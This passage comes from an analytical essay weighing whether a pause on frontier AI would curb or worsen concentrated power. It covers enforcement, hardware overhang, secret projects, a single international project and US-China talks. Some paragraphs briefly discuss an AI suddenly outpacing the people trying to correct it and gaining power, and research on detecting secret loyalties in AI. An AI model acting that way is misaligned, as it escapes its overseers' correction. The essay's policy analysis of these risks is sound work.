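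Solutions can also conflict. Corrigible AI lets people correct their moral mistakes but makes a coup easier, and giving everyone powerful AI guards against a dictator but also arms terrorists. The chance of solving everything could then be lower than 33%, which strengthens the case for taking time to find compatible solutions. Power concentration also affects the other problems, because a dictator would decide what happens to the unemployed, to animals and to AI systems. The example also leaves out alignment, which a pause would help with, so someone who thinks alignment is far from solved should set the threshold lower.

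### Remedies that let development continue

Hadshar wrote *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a guide to the danger commissioned by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. She lists audits of AI systems' loyalties and better security inside AI companies among the promising remedies. In a comment on her announcement of the guide, Dickens complained that it left out his favourite remedy, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. He has the same complaint about research on post-alignment problems in general, and finds that authors rarely reject a pause but mostly don't mention it.

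He is right that they should discuss it, though their failure to do so isn't evidence that a pause would work better. But like *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, he sets no condition on who could own a safe superintelligence. He calls the ban a stopgap, and to guard against concentrated power, it would have to last until people have dealt with that problem.

Another remedy is to spread AI widely so that no one has much more of it than anyone else. In Dickens's sketch of how this might work, everyone gets an AI assistant that falls well short of superintelligence. Developers then improve it in steps small enough that each new version could not defeat all the old ones together, and they give each version to everyone before taking the next step. A company that kept a new model for itself would therefore lose a conflict with the rest of the world.

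He gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of working, and argues that it would be no easier to arrange than a pause. Someone would have to make every developer advance slowly, so governments would still need a binding treaty, a way to monitor chips, and the ability to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated. His argument is convincing for his version of the plan, in which the balance must hold at every step. A government could take a more modest step without a treaty, such as buying its military AI from several companies, but that would protect it only while the companies stayed roughly level.

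Aguirre also doubts that freely available models would spread power. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, he notes that users can usually strip out the models' safety measures. He adds that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems although free alternatives have existed for years.

### How to use the extra time

A pause by itself would not reduce concentrated power. If governments halted frontier development for ten years and did nothing else, the same few companies could start again with the same owners. The companies might be richer, since they could keep selling their existing models.

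Power concentration may still be the problem on Dickens's list that would benefit most from extra time. Dickens admits that a pause might not improve the chances of solving some of the others, because most people don't care about wild animals or the welfare of AI systems. Most people do care about being ruled by someone they can't remove. 80,000 Hours notes that even most powerful people today have an interest in preventing extreme concentration, since they could lose out to their rivals. People could also draw on long experience of limiting rulers with courts, legislatures and divided command of the army.

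Aguirre considers a halt to smarter-than-human AI the first and most important step against concentrated power. After that, he wants public or non-profit organisations to develop AI under democratic oversight. AI companies would pay the people whose data trained their models, and a public fund would own shares in the companies and pay dividends to citizens. He would also give everyone access to an AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user's interests ahead of its maker's.

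These measures would spread money and everyday influence but do little to stop a coup. To guard against one, legislators could use a pause to write Forethought's rules on military AI into law before armies depend on AI. Researchers could work on detecting secret loyalties and on designing an AI that accepts changes only from a legitimate process. They would have to test that design on existing models, and could not be sure the results would carry over to a superintelligence.

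Laws can also be repealed, and 80,000 Hours warns that powerful people might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. A legislature could spend the whole pause building a good system of oversight, and a later president could abolish it just before development resumed. A treaty that allowed the pause to end only if those safeguards were still in place would make this harder, because other governments could then refuse to let development restart.

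## Whether a pause would itself concentrate power

Anyone able to stop the world's richest companies from building AI would hold a great deal of power. Some opponents of a pause therefore argue that it could create the very danger campaigners warn about. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports serious efforts to restrain AI development. But in a March 2026 essay, he says that of the ways restraint could do more harm than good, concentrating power worries him most. He adds that unrestrained development concentrates power too, so a pause has to be compared with what companies and governments would do without one.

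### What inspectors would have to watch

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued that a lasting worldwide pause would probably need something close to a world government. Any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to get rid of tax havens even though the reward for holding out there is much smaller. Cheating would also get cheaper, because the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. A ban that made hardware ten times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade. Better training methods would also reduce the number of chips needed to cheat. Inspectors who began with a few huge data centres would end up policing ordinary computers and what researchers tell each other.

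Barnett objects to an indefinite pause that lasts for decades, and is undecided about a short one. PauseAI's proposal could easily become the kind he fears, because it would last until people can build provably safe AI, which Barnett thinks would probably take decades.

Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, raises a similar worry about David Krueger's call for international limits on AI. Mattila writes that AI systems are ultimately code and information, so controls on them would violate the spirit of the First Amendment and perhaps its letter. He also expects heavy regulation to concentrate power in the firms with the best political connections. He accepts strict controls on nuclear weapons, but wants a convincing account of how software could cause a comparable disaster before governments get similar authority over AI.

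How intrusive it would be to enforce a pause depends on what the pause covers. Advanced chip production relies on a handful of companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, so inspectors could monitor it without monitoring the general public. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need special buildings and a lot of electricity. Inspecting the work inside them would expose companies' secrets, and perhaps customers' data, but would not require searching anyone's home.

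Research on better algorithms is much harder to police. A small team can do some of it in an ordinary office. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no secret project exists would be "extremely scary", and much worse than anything needed to control chips. He recalls that the Soviet Union was able to run a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty against it, because the treaty had no effective inspections. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* nevertheless supports a pause on relevant algorithmic improvements, while admitting that it would be harder to enforce than limits on hardware. Barnett's and Mattila's objections apply most strongly to this part of PauseAI's programme.

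Krueger's answer is to remove AI hardware instead of monitoring people. In his interviews with Mattila in April and June 2026, he proposed getting rid of giant AI data centres, recent chips and advanced chipmaking techniques, while letting people keep their consumer devices. The alternative he described was to let advanced AI spread and then require humans to make the important decisions. Because people can run AI software on their own computers, enforcing that requirement would mean the government had to watch what everyone does with every computer. Krueger calls this approach "lock it down" and rejects it because he thinks it would concentrate power and probably fail anyway.

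This answers much of Mattila's objection. Closing a chip factory is a drastic intervention in business, but it requires no surveillance of citizens. Closing factories would also halt most of the fall in hardware prices on which Barnett's argument partly relies. But algorithms could still improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued while the leading project stood still, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

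Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could make a chip-based pause work for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades. But Krueger told Mattila that the technical problems of controlling AI could well take decades to solve. If they do, governments may eventually have to choose between ending the pause and adopting the surveillance he rejects.

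Governments would probably end the pause. A government unwilling to give up the profits from AI is unlikely to submit to a world police force to protect a ban on it. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger evidence that a very long pause would collapse than that it would produce a tyranny, and he allows for both possibilities.

### A sudden jump when the pause ends

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) shares Barnett's fear of tyranny but focuses on a pause that covers software but not hardware. The computing power that a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, developers could use all of that improvement immediately. Belrose warns that one or a handful of AIs might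 suddenly become far more capable and gain immense power.

She means power held by the AIs themselves. She argues that gradual progress lets researchers find mistakes in each system and use trusted older systems to help check the next one. After a sudden jump, the new AI might be much smarter than all the people and older AIs trying to correct it.

A sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause could also help people plotting a coup. Forethought's coup scenarios often depend on one group having much better AI than everyone else, and the company with the most chips when the ban ended might gain that lead. *We're Not Ready* adds that a temporary ban only on large training runs could lead to extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race.

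PauseAI replies that it also wants to pause relevant hardware improvements, and that nobody should lift the ban until they know how to build safe AI, including on better hardware. If the safety tests work, this is a good answer to Belrose's worry about dangerous AI, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that people will use AI to gain power, because a perfectly safe AI could still put its owner far ahead of everyone else.

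Freezing hardware may also leave most of the problem in place. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given result would halve 15 times during a ten-year pause, and developers could get about 33,000 times as much out of the same chips. Even at a quarter of that rate, the gain would be about 13-fold, close to the 16-fold gain from hardware that worries Belrose. A long pause would therefore have to either restrict research as well, which might involve extensive surveillance, or end in small steps. Belrose doubts that governments would manage a careful phase-out. Governments could improve the odds by writing a schedule into the treaty at the start, with limits on how much computing power any one project could use at each step.

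### Who keeps the best AI during a pause

Under PauseAI's plan, the leading companies would keep their existing models, but a pause on training might still narrow their lead. PauseAI accepts that many companies could catch up during a pause, and discusses this as a possible danger because the newcomers may care less about safety. For anyone worried about concentrated power, it would be an advantage, because ten companies with similar models are a smaller threat than one company with a much better model.

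Companies could catch up only if the limit applied equally to everyone. If the rule banned only new training, a company that already had an unreleased model well above the limit could keep using it internally while its rivals were forbidden to build an equal. Governments could avoid this by also limiting the use of powerful models. Krueger's proposal would limit use more bluntly, since the largest models could not run at full scale without the data centres he wants to remove. His plan would cost the economy far more than PauseAI's, but it would leave less power with today's AI companies.

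An exemption for the armed forces would be more dangerous. Governments would be tempted to demand one, just as the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty while other members promised not to acquire any. A president could then command the only AI still improving, while civilian researchers, journalists and the legislature were limited to old models. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought recommended giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to frontier AI so that the executive isn't alone in having it.

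Secret projects would have a similar effect. In the informal conversation that makes up most of *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, points out that weapons of mass destruction have little everyday use and that a state has to reveal them to benefit from them. AI is useful even when its owner keeps it secret. A government that cheated on a pause could quietly use its AI for strategy, forecasting and propaganda, and would gain more if everyone else complied.

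Like Mattila, Antra expects lobbyists and political operators to capture the rules. The writer who published the conversation had favoured a pause and was more wary of one afterwards, but still thought that people could design good rules if they did so before a crisis. Capture is a real danger, especially in the wording of exemptions. But companies also lobby when there is no pause, and a simple ban with no exemptions gives lobbyists fewer provisions to influence than a complicated licensing system.

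### A single international project

Some people who want to restrain AI would put all frontier development into one international organisation. Nobody would then need to race, and inspectors could treat any large project outside it as illegal. But anyone who took over the organisation would control the world's best AI, and no rival could resist them.

PauseAI says it does not propose a single organisation for AI development. It argues that one organisation would be easier to control but would also be a single point of failure, which "human greed and stupidity" could exploit. An older draft, *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, also warned of a single point of failure when discussing MAGIC, a plan for such an organisation. The later version adds the remark about greed and stupidity but leaves the option open by suggesting that countries discuss a joint project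 once they are cooperating in a pause and no longer racing.

Hadshar is also wary of putting all AI development in one institution. In her interview with Qureshi, she prefers a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that countries created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. An international body would govern AI but pay several competing developers to build it, so a corrupt official could not get the best AI just by taking over one laboratory. However, the body could still favour one developer or demand hidden access to all of them, so its members would also have to monitor it.

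Carlsmith explains why a treaty might gradually lead to a single project even if nobody intended it. Within one country, a regulator can approve products without making them, as the American aviation regulator does with aircraft, and manufacturers go on competing. Rival powers have no equally trusted neutral party. Suppose an American company asks an international agency to approve a new model. To judge whether the model is safe, the agency's inspectors may need to see the company's most valuable methods, and the American government will fear that some of those inspectors work for China. If the methods leak, they could also help secret projects.

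Governments could respond by sharing their methods openly, which would bring them closer to a joint project, or by approving nothing. Carlsmith sees few good alternatives so far, though he hopes AI might help to check a model without revealing how it works. This complicates PauseAI's proposal for an international agency that approves training runs. The agency would put little pressure on countries to merge their projects as long as it refused every run. The pressure would come once it had to approve some, which is also when PauseAI thinks countries should discuss whether to build AI together.

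### Pausing while China does not

If the United States and its allies paused alone, an authoritarian government might get to superintelligence first. Carlsmith takes this risk seriously and complains that people in AI safety are often unwilling to admit the trade-off. Belrose doubts that a pause would ever include every important country. She expects governments outside it to invest heavily while they have a chance to get ahead.

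PauseAI concedes that a national pause might turn out worse than none if potentially worse actors got to AGI first. This is hard to reconcile with its wish for individual countries, above all the United States, to start pausing immediately. An American pause could be a good first step if it lasted a few months and helped bring China into negotiations, but PauseAI's own argument would count against a pause that continued for years without a treaty.

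Its solution is an international treaty with strong enforcement, and it disputes the common assumption that China would refuse to pause. It says that economic sanctions may be enough to punish countries that break the treaty, but that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. It also relies on American, Dutch and Taiwanese control of the chip supply. These measures might work against a small country, but using them against China would amount to a confrontation between nuclear powers, so a treaty needs Chinese consent.

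PauseAI describes the incentives as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be more favourable to cooperation. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has good reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may far outweigh the benefit of winning. Both countries could then keep to an agreement out of self-interest, as long as each trusted the other to do the same.

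The example depends on both governments believing that the risk of extinction is high. If they thought it was 1%, the prospect of dominating the world might outweigh it. Carlsmith notes that countries unconvinced by that risk might still join a pause to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. That reason is strongest for a country that expects to lose the race, and the country in the lead would need more persuading.

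By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking, but they had agreed to no limits on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and created a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls the talks an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), so the American name makes the talks sound closer to the campaigners' concerns than they are.

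*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had both rebuffed recent calls from inside the American technology industry to slow down. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the AI dialogue had been launched, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

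An incident channel could help prevent a war if an AI from the United States or China attacked computers in the other country. It could also give officials practice in sharing sensitive information. But a treaty would require the two governments to count each other's chips and inspect each other's data centres, and they had not publicly agreed to any such checks. PauseAI may be right that China would join a pause under some conditions, but in 2026 the American government was at least as much of an obstacle.

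### Who gains under each design

Carlsmith also considers a pause that one dominant country imposes on the others, which could happen if treaty talks failed.

| Design | Who gains power | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| National pause | Domestic regulators, and developers in countries that do not pause | A foreign government gets far ahead |
| Treaty with inspections | Member governments, especially those that control chips or can punish violators | Powerful members exempt their armed forces or cheat |
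| Single international project | Whoever runs the project | One takeover captures the best AI in the world |
| Pause imposed by one country | That country's leaders and armed forces | Nobody can make them obey their own rules |

Of the possible kinds of pause, a national one adds least to anyone's power at home, since governments already regulate dangerous technologies, but it may do the most to strengthen a rival abroad. Carlsmith is particularly worried about one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforcing restraint through military dominance. Democracy is only a limited safeguard, since a president with unmatched AI could stage the kind of coup that Forethought describes.

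A treaty that limits chips and large data centres looks like the least dangerous option, if it covers armed forces and keeps its inspectors separate from the developers. But it would spread power among governments more than among citizens. If restarting development required every major member to agree, the Chinese Communist Party and the American president would each have a veto. A veto can stop a rival from racing ahead, but it is not the democratic control that PauseAI demands.

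Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and setting dates on which the enforcers' powers expire. He also raises the possibility of placing approved data centres where other members could attack them if the agreement broke down, so that no central army would have to enforce it. That would be a serious deterrent, but a false accusation of cheating could start a war.

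Expiry dates on the enforcers' powers would conflict with PauseAI's demand for a pause that lasts until AI is safe and under democratic control, because companies might restart before either condition was met. But without expiry dates, the enforcers could keep their powers long after the reason for the pause had gone. A treaty could require members to vote every few years on renewing the inspectors' powers, and keep the limits on AI in force for a fixed period after a failed vote. That would give governments time to replace a corrupt agency without immediately restarting the race.
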